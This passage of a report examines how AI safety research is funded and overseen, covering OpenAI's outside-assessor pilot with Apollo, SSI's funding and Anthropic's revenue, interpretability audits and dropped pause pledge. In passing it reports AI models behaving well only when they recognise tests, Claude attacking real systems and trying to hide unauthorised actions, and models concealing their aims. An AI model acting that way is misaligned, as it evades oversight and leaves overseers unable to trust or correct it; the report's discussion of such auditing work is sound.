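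Restrictions on conversation can keep assessors from finding evidence, because they can request a document only if they know that it exists. An engineer who has seen a model do something strange could tell them where to look, but he may hesitate if his employer will hear that they spoke. He might also remember that only weeks earlier OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said that assessors needed real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and that OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

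Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors and useful questions, but he thought the pilot clearly fell short of the pledge. OpenAI presented it as meeting commitments made under the White House Accord and didn't mention what Altman had said in September. Mowshowitz hoped the pilot would lead to something closer to the original pledge.

OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to the sensitive tools and models that mattered most for the claims they were checking.

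This defence has some merit. A lab has good reasons to guard its model weights and methods, and an outsider who could read every message would learn a lot that has nothing to do with safety. Starting with a limited trial is also sensible when neither side has done this before. But the trial falls short of both GovAI's standard and Altman's promise. A six-week or four-month visit isn't continuous, and a model can change a great deal after the assessors leave. Transluce's right of appeal does meet part of GovAI's standard.

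### Apollo's complaint

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the terms didn't meet its own standard for a credible assessment. Apollo was now also saying that OpenAI wouldn't honour those terms.

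If Meinke is right, Apollo can't do what it set out to do. Suppose OpenAI trains a model in ten stages and one of them accidentally rewards subversion. If Apollo can examine only one stage, chosen at random, it has a nine in ten chance of missing the problem. Apollo also couldn't tell from part of a training run whether a model had misbehaved while working inside the company. A report that found nothing wrong would be close to worthless, but OpenAI could still say that outsiders had looked.

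Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the "initial access" the company had intended to give. He said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking. In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) reports both statements and a memo in which Nightingale judged the access too limited to test the claims Apollo had planned to assess.

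The two accounts could be partly compatible. OpenAI had always described Apollo's work as having two stages, with the first report on training, so it may have meant to start small and add more. But its November announcement had promised access to selected public and unreleased models, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour for the first stage alone, which is much more than one part of one model's training. Talks were continuing in the first week of December, and OpenAI may yet widen the access.

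### Company status or the lab's control

All four assessors can see only what OpenAI chooses to show them, and this explains the limits on their work much better than whether they are companies or non-profits. Transluce is a non-profit that takes no money from OpenAI, yet OpenAI approves its staff, can request redactions and forbids it to publish results about internal-only models. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo, a company with investors, has a longer assignment and plans two public reports.

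Four cases are too few to show that legal form makes no difference, especially since OpenAI picked the assessors and gave them different jobs. Legal form may affect what an assessor asks for and how hard it pushes. Apollo wants to sell monitoring tools to the companies that build the most advanced agents, so it has more to lose than METR if it annoys a frontier lab. It bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, and refuses work that would misrepresent its results. Those rules deal with an employee who owns OpenAI shares, but they help less when all of Apollo would benefit from a friendly relationship.

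So far Apollo hasn't behaved like a company afraid of losing a customer. It insisted on the right to explain the assessment's limits before the work began, and it complained publicly within three weeks of announcing the assessment. It may also have had commercial reasons, since its business depends on being trusted as independent. Either way, the incentive served the public. A harder test will come if Apollo finds something seriously wrong with a model that OpenAI is about to release.

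Financial auditing suggests that a legal right to information would help more than a change of legal form. Accounting firms are profit-making businesses, and the companies they audit pay them. In Britain the law gives an auditor the right to see a company's books and to demand explanations from its staff, so a company can't limit an audit to a small part of its records. Apollo and Transluce have no such right at OpenAI. They can only appeal, publish their objections, or leave.

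## Safe Superintelligence: raising billions without a product

Conjecture, Elicit, Goodfire and Apollo all raised money with a product on sale or planned. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) offered investors no prospect of a product until it had built a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded SSI in June 2024, a month after Sutskever left OpenAI, which he had co-founded and served as chief scientist. Levy had also worked at OpenAI. Gross had led AI work at Apple and invested in Conjecture.

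### The founding promise

In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It planned to advance its systems' capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It said that product cycles would not distract its staff and that its business model would leave safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". A company with no product also avoids the problem Hobbhahn worries about, that the product will take people away from research.

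Hetzner (2024) pointed out at the time that the founders had not explained how they would cover their costs or earn investors a return. They also did not say whether they would cap investors' profits, as OpenAI then did. But Gross told Bloomberg that raising capital would not be one of the company's problems, according to Firstpost.

SSI's founders thought the world lacked a laboratory that would go straight for superintelligence without selling weaker systems on the way. Unusually, they didn't name a neglected line of research, such as interpretability or tests for scheming. When Reuters asked that September how SSI would decide what counted as safe, Sutskever said this would take significant research and that he had no definitive answers yet (*Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup Safe Superintelligence*).

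### Three rounds of funding

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global, SV Angel, NFDG; lead unclear |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks (lead), Alphabet, Nvidia |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, according to press reports | Unpublished | Nvidia |

SSI had ten employees when it raised its first billion, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI cofounder's new AI startup SSI raises $1 billion*, so investors valued it at $500 million per employee. The money was all cash rather than credit with a cloud computing company, according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024), and this left SSI free to choose its own suppliers. Axios attributed the size of the round to the founders' pedigree. Business Day (2024) similarly described it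 as a bet on exceptional talent, at a time when investors were generally losing interest in companies that might go years without a profit.

SSI's valuation then rose quickly. On 7 February 2025, Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* reported talks at a valuation of at least $20 billion. Eleven days later, Fortune (2025) relayed a report that the valuation was over $30 billion and that Greenoaks, a San Francisco venture firm, planned to invest $500 million. SSI still had no revenue and had published no research. If the valuations in the first round and in April both include the money raised, the first investors' $1 billion bought a fifth of the company, and by April their shares were worth $6 billion on paper.

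They could perhaps have turned some of that paper value into cash in 2025, when Meta offered to buy SSI, but Sutskever refused. Gross left for Meta that June, Sutskever took over as chief executive and Levy became president. In November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever why a co-founder would leave a company that was making breakthroughs. Sutskever said that Gross had "in some sense said yes" to Meta, had got a lot of money he could use soon, and was the only person from SSI to join Meta. This explains Gross's departure reasonably well, but it doesn't show how the research was going.

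The refusal of Meta's offer is the best evidence that SSI's founders can stick to their plan when tempted by money. Meta's price is unpublished, but an offer anywhere near $32 billion would have given the first investors several times their money within about a year, which most venture-backed founders would have found hard to turn down.

### Nvidia's reasons

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, had already joined the 2025 round. In July 2026 it made a much larger investment, which NVIDIA (2026) called "substantial" without giving a figure. SSI also got access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform, and expected its computing power to grow tenfold within a year. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes a post in which SSI wrote, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling."

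Nvidia said it made the deal after getting "rare access" to SSI's research. This is the nearest thing to an outside assessment of that research, and Nvidia's engineers are well able to judge whether a method might work on a bigger computer. But Nvidia also gains a customer. SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) says Nvidia's money will probably come back to it as chip purchases.

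If SSI spends the whole $5 billion on Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each dollar after production costs, Nvidia would get $3.5 billion back and its shares in SSI would effectively cost $1.5 billion. The discount is smaller if Nvidia could have sold the chips to someone else, which is likely while chips are scarce. Either way, Nvidia can do well from this deal even if SSI never builds a superintelligence, so the deal is weaker evidence of investors' patience than the first two rounds.

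The three rounds total $8 billion. Another Chinese report, 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), cites the data company PitchBook's count of $7 billion before Nvidia's latest investment, which would bring the total to $12 billion. But Sutskever said in November 2025 that the company had raised $3 billion. For PitchBook's count to be right, the company would have had to raise another $4 billion in the following eight months without anyone reporting it. The $8 billion total is more likely.

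### What SSI has shown the public

SSI had released no model, product, research paper or public demonstration in 29 months, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), a forecast dated 14 November. The company has about 50 employees, but nobody outside it and its investors can say how many work on safety.

In August Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said that SSI was about to launch its first model, but no launch followed. Globes reported around the same time that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. It didn't quote any of them, so the claim is weak. If it is true, SSI had begun to lose its protection from commercial pressure after two years.

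Sutskever had already become less sure about waiting. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of the market, because companies that compete there face difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time, which he called a pragmatic reason, and because he now saw a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see it.

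The second reason is safety. Sutskever thinks that even most AI researchers can't really imagine a much more powerful system, and that reading an essay about one is no substitute for watching it work. He expects that if people saw such systems, governments and the public would want to act and AI companies would become much more careful. He said he now placed more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect SSI's plans. Patel added that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. Sutskever replied that even under the original plan "you would still do a gradual release".

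An early release would not prove that investors had forced SSI to abandon its promise, because Sutskever publicly gave reasons for an early release eight months before Nvidia's large investment. But the pragmatic reason is probably at least partly about money, since a company with no income can't wait indefinitely. If SSI starts selling a model, outsiders will have trouble telling which reason mattered more.

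### A share in a possible superintelligence

When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the company was focusing on research for now and that "the answer to that question will reveal itself". An ordinary startup would struggle to raise $10 million with that answer. SSI can raise money with it because its investors are betting on a small chance of an enormous return.

FutureSearch mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have trillion-dollar valuations. Suppose an investor buys shares at SSI's $32 billion valuation and thinks the company will end up worth either $1 trillion or nothing. She breaks even on average if the chance of success is 3.2% ($32 billion ÷ $1 trillion). If later funding rounds halve her share, she needs 6.4%. An investor who gives Sutskever a one in ten chance of success therefore has reason to buy, even though SSI will probably fail. Meta's offer also suggests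 that the shares would be worth something if the research went poorly, because large companies will pay a lot for a team like this.

None of this depends on safety research having value of its own. On its page about the investment, Sequoia Capital simply repeats SSI's phrase about one goal and one product. To an investor, safety is a property the product needs before anyone can sell it. That gives investors some reason to fund safety work, but only as much as a buyer or regulator would insist on. Investors would also suffer if a superintelligence went badly wrong, but so would everyone else, and that risk has not stopped people from investing in SSI's rivals.

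The little Sutskever has said about the research fits this account. He wants to understand generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learnt to new situations. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, while AI models need vastly more examples and still make odd mistakes. Sutskever suspects that poor generalisation also causes much of the difficulty of alignment. For instance, a model that learnt to be honest in ordinary conversations might lie in a situation unlike any in its training, and better generalisation might prevent this.

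If Sutskever is right, the same discovery would make AI both safer and far more useful, and investors could fund it without caring about safety. The discovery would not be enough by itself, because a model that had learned the wrong goal would pursue it reliably everywhere. Sutskever suggested giving AI the goal of caring about all sentient life, possibly including AIs. Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so this could be a poor way to keep people in control. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. He also thought it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, but wasn't sure how. These ideas are at an early stage, and SSI has not published any work that would let other researchers test them.

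### How long the money will last

SSI doesn't publish accounts, so this estimate assumes that it has spent $1 billion so far, has $7 billion left, and spends $2 million a year on each employee, including overheads. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) forecasts that SSI will have about 0.29 gigawatts of computing power in 2028 (the industry measures large data centres by the electricity they draw). If a gigawatt costs $10 billion a year, that much computing power would cost $2.9 billion a year. The Nvidia deal was meant to multiply SSI's computing power by ten, so a reasonable guess at its yearly computing bill before the deal is a tenth of that, or $290 million.

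| Staff and computing | Yearly cost | How long $7 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people, computing as before the deal | $390 million | 18 years |
| 50 people, ten times the computing | $3.0 billion | 2.3 years |
| 200 people, ten times the computing | $3.3 billion | 2.1 years |
| 200 people, one gigawatt | $10.4 billion | 8 months |

Even at these rates, salaries barely affect how long the money lasts. Hiring 150 more people shortens that period by less than three months, while the extra computing power cuts it from 18 years to a little over two. The additional $4 billion that PitchBook reports, if it exists, would add about 16 months to the period in the second row.

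Sutskever told Patel that it would take 5 to 20 years, or until between 2030 and 2045, to build a system that learns as well as a person and could then surpass people. At its old rate of spending, SSI could have waited for most of that period. At the new rate, its money runs out in early 2029, before the earliest date he gave. SSI would have to stay small for $8 billion to be the enormous runway FutureSearch describes, one that protects the research from commercial pressure.

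SSI will almost certainly have to raise money again before it has the product it promised. It may be able to do so without launching anything, since Nvidia invested after a private look at the research and other investors might accept the same. But they will want to see a more capable system each time, and a demonstration may impress them without testing whether the system is safe.

### Whether this helps neglected research

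SSI shows that investors will fund years of research without sales, and let a founder refuse a buyer, if the potential return is large enough. Sutskever argued that having no product leaves more of the money for research. Rival labs spend much of theirs on running models for customers, and on engineers and salespeople, so he thought the gap in research spending was smaller than the headline figures suggest. Patel replied that OpenAI was estimated to spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that OpenAI divides this among many projects. He pointed out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed no more than 64 chips in any one experiment.

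Other founders, even capable ones, may struggle to find investors this patient. SSI's first round was about a hundred times what Conjecture raised in 2022, and the main difference was Sutskever's record, which includes some of the most important discoveries in modern AI.

Investors also give similar sums to labs that never promised to put safety first. In the spring of 2026, NVIDIA invested in Thinking Machines Lab, which builds AI that businesses can customise, and agreed to a partnership involving at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. If NVIDIA makes much the same deal with Thinking Machines as with Safe Superintelligence, the safety mission probably isn't why investors fund Safe Superintelligence.

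SSI's example suggests that a lack of sales is less of an obstacle to research than a lack of anything to own. Its investors accept the risk that worried Arrow because the possible return is so large, and SSI prevents copying by keeping its work secret. Neither solution helps someone who wants to publish a test for deception that every lab can use, or to spend ten years on the mathematics of idealised reasoners. Such work offers no trillion-dollar return, and the test is valuable mainly if other people copy it.

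Secrecy also means that SSI's research could be lost if the company fails, whereas other safety startups can leave behind published work. Researchers everywhere could still use Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders after it closed. SSI has raised about 800 times what Conjecture raised in 2022 and has published nothing. If it closed, other researchers would get only what its staff remembered and were free to share. Sutskever told Reuters in 2024 that he hoped to make SSI's safety research public, "Perhaps not all of it, but certainly some." Until that happens, donors and researchers can't tell whether SSI's safety work is ahead of its capabilities, as the founders promised, or even whether it has done much safety work.

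## Anthropic: safety research paid for by selling frontier models

Unlike Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing and has published nothing, Anthropic sells Claude, one of the world's most capable AI models, and publishes a great deal of safety research. It is the largest company to have started from a safety argument, so if revenue from selling models can sustain research that no customer pays for, it should do so at Anthropic.

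### The founding argument

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others, most of them from OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that the worst dangers would probably appear first in the most capable models, and that some safety methods work only on such models. Safety researchers therefore need frontier models to study. Labs guard their models, so an independent group would have to train its own. The expense soon exceeds what donors can give, so the group would have to take investors' money and eventually sell something. The founders also expected other companies to build these models anyway, and thought it better to have a lab that cared about safety among the leaders.

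The point about access has held up well. Apollo could study how training changed o3's motives only because OpenAI shared unfinished versions of the model. But Apollo got that access without building a rival to OpenAI, so running a frontier lab isn't the only way to study frontier models.

Investors paid for Anthropic's early research before it had customers, and like Conjecture's investors, they had reasons beyond profit. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, led the first round of $124 million in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried led a much larger round the next year. Anthropic published its first big interpretability paper in December 2021, more than a year before it put Claude on sale.

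People who hold Anthropic up as an example for other companies are usually claiming that its sales pay for safety research, that others would have neglected this research, and that the research does more good than selling frontier models does harm. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the last.

### Revenue and the research budget

Anthropic applied for a stock market listing in October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that its revenue for the first half of the year was about 13.5 times that of a year earlier. It also had a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for the rise in value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares. The operating loss was $693 million, and the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it used.

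Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. He adds that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has used up only about $10 billion of outside funding in five years.

Strictly speaking, a cross-subsidy comes out of profit, and whether Anthropic makes a profit depends on whether the shares it gives its staff count as an expense. Before counting those shares and non-cash charitable gifts, it made $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026. It lost money once they are included, and Sacra, a research firm, puts the operating loss for the first nine months at $1.26 billion. Customers now provide enough cash to run the company, but shareholders still bear part of the cost of its staff.

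None of the filing's headline figures covers safety research alone, and American accounting rules don't require Anthropic to report it separately from other research and development. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the alignment team develops ways to train Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, tests whether its models stay that way, and works on Claude's persona. A separate figure would also be hard to interpret, because customers want an honest, pleasant assistant and so already pay for some of this work.

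By a rough estimate, Anthropic can easily afford the rest. If 300 of its 5,300 employees do safety research, at $2 million each per year including computers, the research would cost $600 million a year, or 0.9% of revenue at the third-quarter annual rate of about $67 billion. Five times that cost would still be less than 5% of revenue. Anthropic's customers now pay it about $10 million every 80 minutes, as much as Conjecture raised in 2022.

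The published work also suggests that the teams are large. Anthropic lists 50 posts by its alignment team and 35 by its interpretability team. One interpretability paper from May 2026 has 20 authors, as many people as Conjecture employed in 2024.

Anthropic will still be under pressure to grow. Press reports before the listing gave a target valuation of $1.5–2 trillion. At the worked budget's multiple of 15 times yearly revenue, that would require revenue of $100–133 billion a year, 1.5 to 2 times the third-quarter rate. Bernstein found that after companies listed, inventors tended to leave and the patents of those who stayed became less influential. Anthropic's founders and a trust with no financial stake will keep control of the board, which may help protect the research. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to protect it. The company warned investors that many employees joined for its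 safety mission and might leave if they felt it wasn't living up to that mission.

### From a toy model to release audits

Research that nobody outside the company would buy can still find a use inside it, as the history of sparse autoencoders shows. In October 2023 Anthropic's interpretability team published a study of a single-layer language model, far too small to be useful. The team used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which responded to something recognisable, such as DNA sequences or legal language. Conjecture's researchers had published early work on the same idea the year before.

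In May 2024 the team applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model with paying customers, and extracted millions of features, including some connected with deception and flattery. For a day, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude in which the team had turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. This version brought up the bridge whatever people asked. The demonstration was good publicity, but nobody at Anthropic depended on the technique yet.

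That changed in September 2025, when the staff assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release needed to know whether it was behaving well only because it recognised their tests. Sparse autoencoders helped show that training had strengthened the model's internal representations of fake or suspicious situations. But as Nanda emphasises, the researchers needed only a very simple method to suppress that awareness and bring back some of the bad behaviour, so the result was only partly due to the years of work on autoencoders.

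A method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in 2026 builds on the same idea but replaces the long list of features with a description in ordinary words. They rewarded one model for writing descriptions that let a second model rebuild the original activity. They never rewarded the first model for truthfulness, but its descriptions still became more informative. For example, the descriptions revealed that a model had inferred a user's gender or occupation from context.

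The researchers also gave the method to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without it, and could succeed even with no access to the model's training data. Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release and confirmed the findings with other techniques.

The first audit came about two years after the toy model and nearly four years after the programme began. A startup with two or three years' cash could hardly have waited that long. Anthropic also published what it found, including that its tests had made Sonnet 4.5 look better than it was. But it released both models, and there is no public sign that an interpretability finding has ever stopped a release. The staff who assess its models clearly want this research, but it's less clear how much power they have over the staff who sell the models.

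### The interpretability team's new priorities

The research has since changed to meet the needs of the rest of the company. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of how neural networks operate. Over the past year it has moved to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned intentions that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

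This is partly because a model's written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported a similar trend in its own models. Claude has also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions it wasn't allowed to take, and somebody has to find out what it was "thinking" at the time. Lindsey adds that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", which gives the team another urgent problem.

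This change is consistent with Anthropic's founding purpose, since the company set out to do safety research on frontier models and the team is now doing it more directly. But it takes people away from the most ambitious version of interpretability, which is complete reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's team made the same change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither team ever had to find its own customers, yet both have given up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal. That leaves more of the work to universities and to Goodfire, which does have to find customers.

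Investors are unlikely to have caused the change. It happened in the year that Anthropic prepared to go public, but Lindsey's reasons for it are specific and would apply equally to a non-profit with the same access. The team has also kept some basic science, on how models think and how they apply what they have learnt to new situations. A cross-subsidy can protect researchers from outside customers, but colleagues at a frontier lab will still bring them many urgent problems.

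### Whether others would have done the research

By January 2025, researchers at many organizations were working on interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which sets out the field's unsolved questions, lists at least six contributors from Apollo, three from Anthropic, and others from Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several non-profits.

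Amodei has also given a commercial reason to fund interpretability. He argues that businesses avoid using AI in high-stakes finance and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set the limits of a model's behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. If interpretability would open up those markets, any large AI company has a reason to pay for it.

Only Anthropic could have audited Opus 4.6, because outsiders can't study Claude's internals. But it would be odd to count the audit as research that would have been neglected without Anthropic, since Opus 4.6 wouldn't exist without Anthropic either.

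The better argument is that Anthropic releases methods other people can reuse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions of their method for popular open models. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* an improved tool for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its calculations, and released the code and a demonstration online. Arrow would have expected a company to keep such methods from its competitors, but Anthropic can afford to give them away because it earns its money from Claude.

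Anthropic's researchers might have produced some of this elsewhere, since good interpretability researchers had other offers. The subsidy also probably doesn't reach the research with the fewest buyers. Anthropic describes two parts of its alignment team's work, and neither includes agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised reasoners. That theory won't help anyone decide next month whether to release a model, so it has no customer inside a frontier lab either.

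### The promise to pause

In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, if its safety measures weren't ready. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the charges that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, brought against Anthropic that November.

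A company that pays for research by selling frontier models has a lot to lose from a pause. Anthropic could go on selling its existing models, but customers would soon move to better ones. The 2026 results suggest how quickly this could happen. The half-year and third-quarter figures imply that revenue grew by about 146% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a period when customers disliked several new versions of Claude and OpenAI's models were impressive, while others attribute it to the summer.

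Anthropic's position, as Mowshowitz reads the filing, is that slowing down works only if the whole industry does it. One reasonable argument for this is that if Anthropic stopped alone, the other labs would probably reach dangerous capabilities about as soon anyway, and Anthropic would have less money for research and less influence. But every lab can make the same argument about its rivals. A promise to pause is also most useful when a lab would lose a lot by keeping it, so a lab that drops it because competitors wouldn't stop does so in the situation the promise was meant for.

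In the same month, Anthropic set itself public goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met one of them in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around the safeguards that stop people using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. The goal was for the system to match everything that the participants in Anthropic's public reward scheme could find together. This work is useful, and outsiders can see whether Anthropic meets its deadlines, but goals like this one don't limit how fast it trains new models.

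### AI that speeds up AI research

Critics worry most about AI systems that build better AI systems, because progress could become too fast for anyone to control. Anthropic shares this worry, but Mowshowitz says that its core business plan is to build such systems, and that the company tells investors in the filing that it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI had sped up Anthropic's model development, reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The speed estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and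 fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason to keep it secret if you fear a race, but it also means that Anthropic is using methods it considers powerful enough to speed up its rivals.

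METR has criticized Anthropic's own accounts of this risk. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. Anthropic published its next risk report in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. So outside scrutiny has had some effect, and Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR unusual access.

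Anthropic's other answer is that AI can speed up safety research too. Its *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude searched the literature, proposed fixes and trained models on its own to address ten kinds of alignment failure, such as violating people's privacy. For all ten, it improved the models' scores on the target benchmarks without making them less capable. But Anthropic concedes that the success of alignment research is enormously hard to measure. AI makes the fastest progress on tasks with checkable answers, and it is much easier to check whether a model has become better at programming than whether it has stopped hiding its aims. Automation could therefore speed up safety research and still leave it further behind capabilities research.

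### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. The signatories include Judea Pearl, a pioneer of AI, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

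People who disagree this much can hardly share a view of what a safe company would do. Soares presumably wants Anthropic to pause, and Verdon presumably doesn't. The statement is good evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic's motives, but it helps little in judging the research. Its complaint is about what Anthropic does to earn money and how it uses the reputation that the research brings. Nothing in it contradicts the claim that Anthropic does safety research and pays for it with sales.

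### Research gained and time lost

Whether Anthropic's safety research outweighs any harm the company does depends partly on how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because Anthropic exists. Suppose that without Anthropic it would arrive in ten years, and other researchers would do 100 units of useful safety work a year, or 1,000 in total. If Anthropic raises this to 130 units a year, the field would reach 1,000 units in about 7.7 years (1,000 ÷ 130). By this measure, Anthropic does more good than harm if it brings dangerous AI forward by less than about 2.3 years.

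These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how much Anthropic is assumed to contribute. If it added only 10 units a year, the limit would be about 11 months. The calculation also treats all research as equally useful, while Anthropic would argue that work on the most capable models is worth more than work on older ones. Its critics would object that governments also need time, which extra papers don't give them.

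Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up the field. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its earlier pace, but didn't estimate how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without a third strong competitor. If they would have moved just as fast, Anthropic has sped up the field very little. But Anthropic's success drew money and talent into the race, and each strong Claude model gave its rivals a reason to hurry. Anthropic has warned investors that it could easily fall behind, which gives some support to the view that its rivals would have moved just as fast without it, since a lab with rivals that close probably isn't setting the pace alone. The warning also makes it less likely that Anthropic could persuade those rivals to slow down by setting an example, which was part of the reason for founding the company.

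## Legal and financial devices meant to protect the research

Anthropic now has public shareholders, but its founders and a trust with no stake in its profits still choose the whole board. Smaller safety companies have made similar arrangements. Apollo Research reserves board seats for independent directors, and the startup Luthien gives its founders extra votes. Others try to protect research by picking sympathetic investors or setting aside part of the budget for it.

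Few of these devices have been tested in a real conflict. A Delaware court has ruled on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors. OpenAI's non-profit board fired the company's chief executive, but he returned within days. OpenAI also promised an alignment team a share of its computing power, then broke up the team.

### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and Luthien are both incorporated in Delaware. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter, but it doesn't set how much weight each should get. The law therefore allows a board with $20 million to spend to keep twenty researchers whose work nobody buys, even if an investor complains. It also allows the board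 to close the team and hire salespeople, on the reasoning that a bigger company will do more good later.

The code protects directors in both cases. They meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and don't choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict, so a director who would profit from closing the team can still vote to close it.

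Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, not donors or members of the public. Together they must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million of shares if that is less. At Goodfire, a private company worth $1.25 billion in February, 2% was $25 million of shares. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so about 22,500 shares would be enough. The listing has made the duty much easier to enforce at Anthropic, though most people who own that many shares want a profit.

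A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it is promoting its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and the company can keep the report private unless its charter or bylaws say otherwise. Founders who want more protection could require a public report that includes the number of people working on the gap the company was founded to fill.

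The law firm Wilson Sonsini, which advised Anthropic on its listing, describes a Delaware ruling on directors' duties in a dispute over the sale of a public benefit corporation. The court raised the possibility of stricter review for such a sale and suggested that the directors' process would have passed it, but applied the code's ordinary protection for directors. Judges usually examine directors most closely when the company is being sold, so the ruling is discouraging for anyone who hopes a court will protect a research team.

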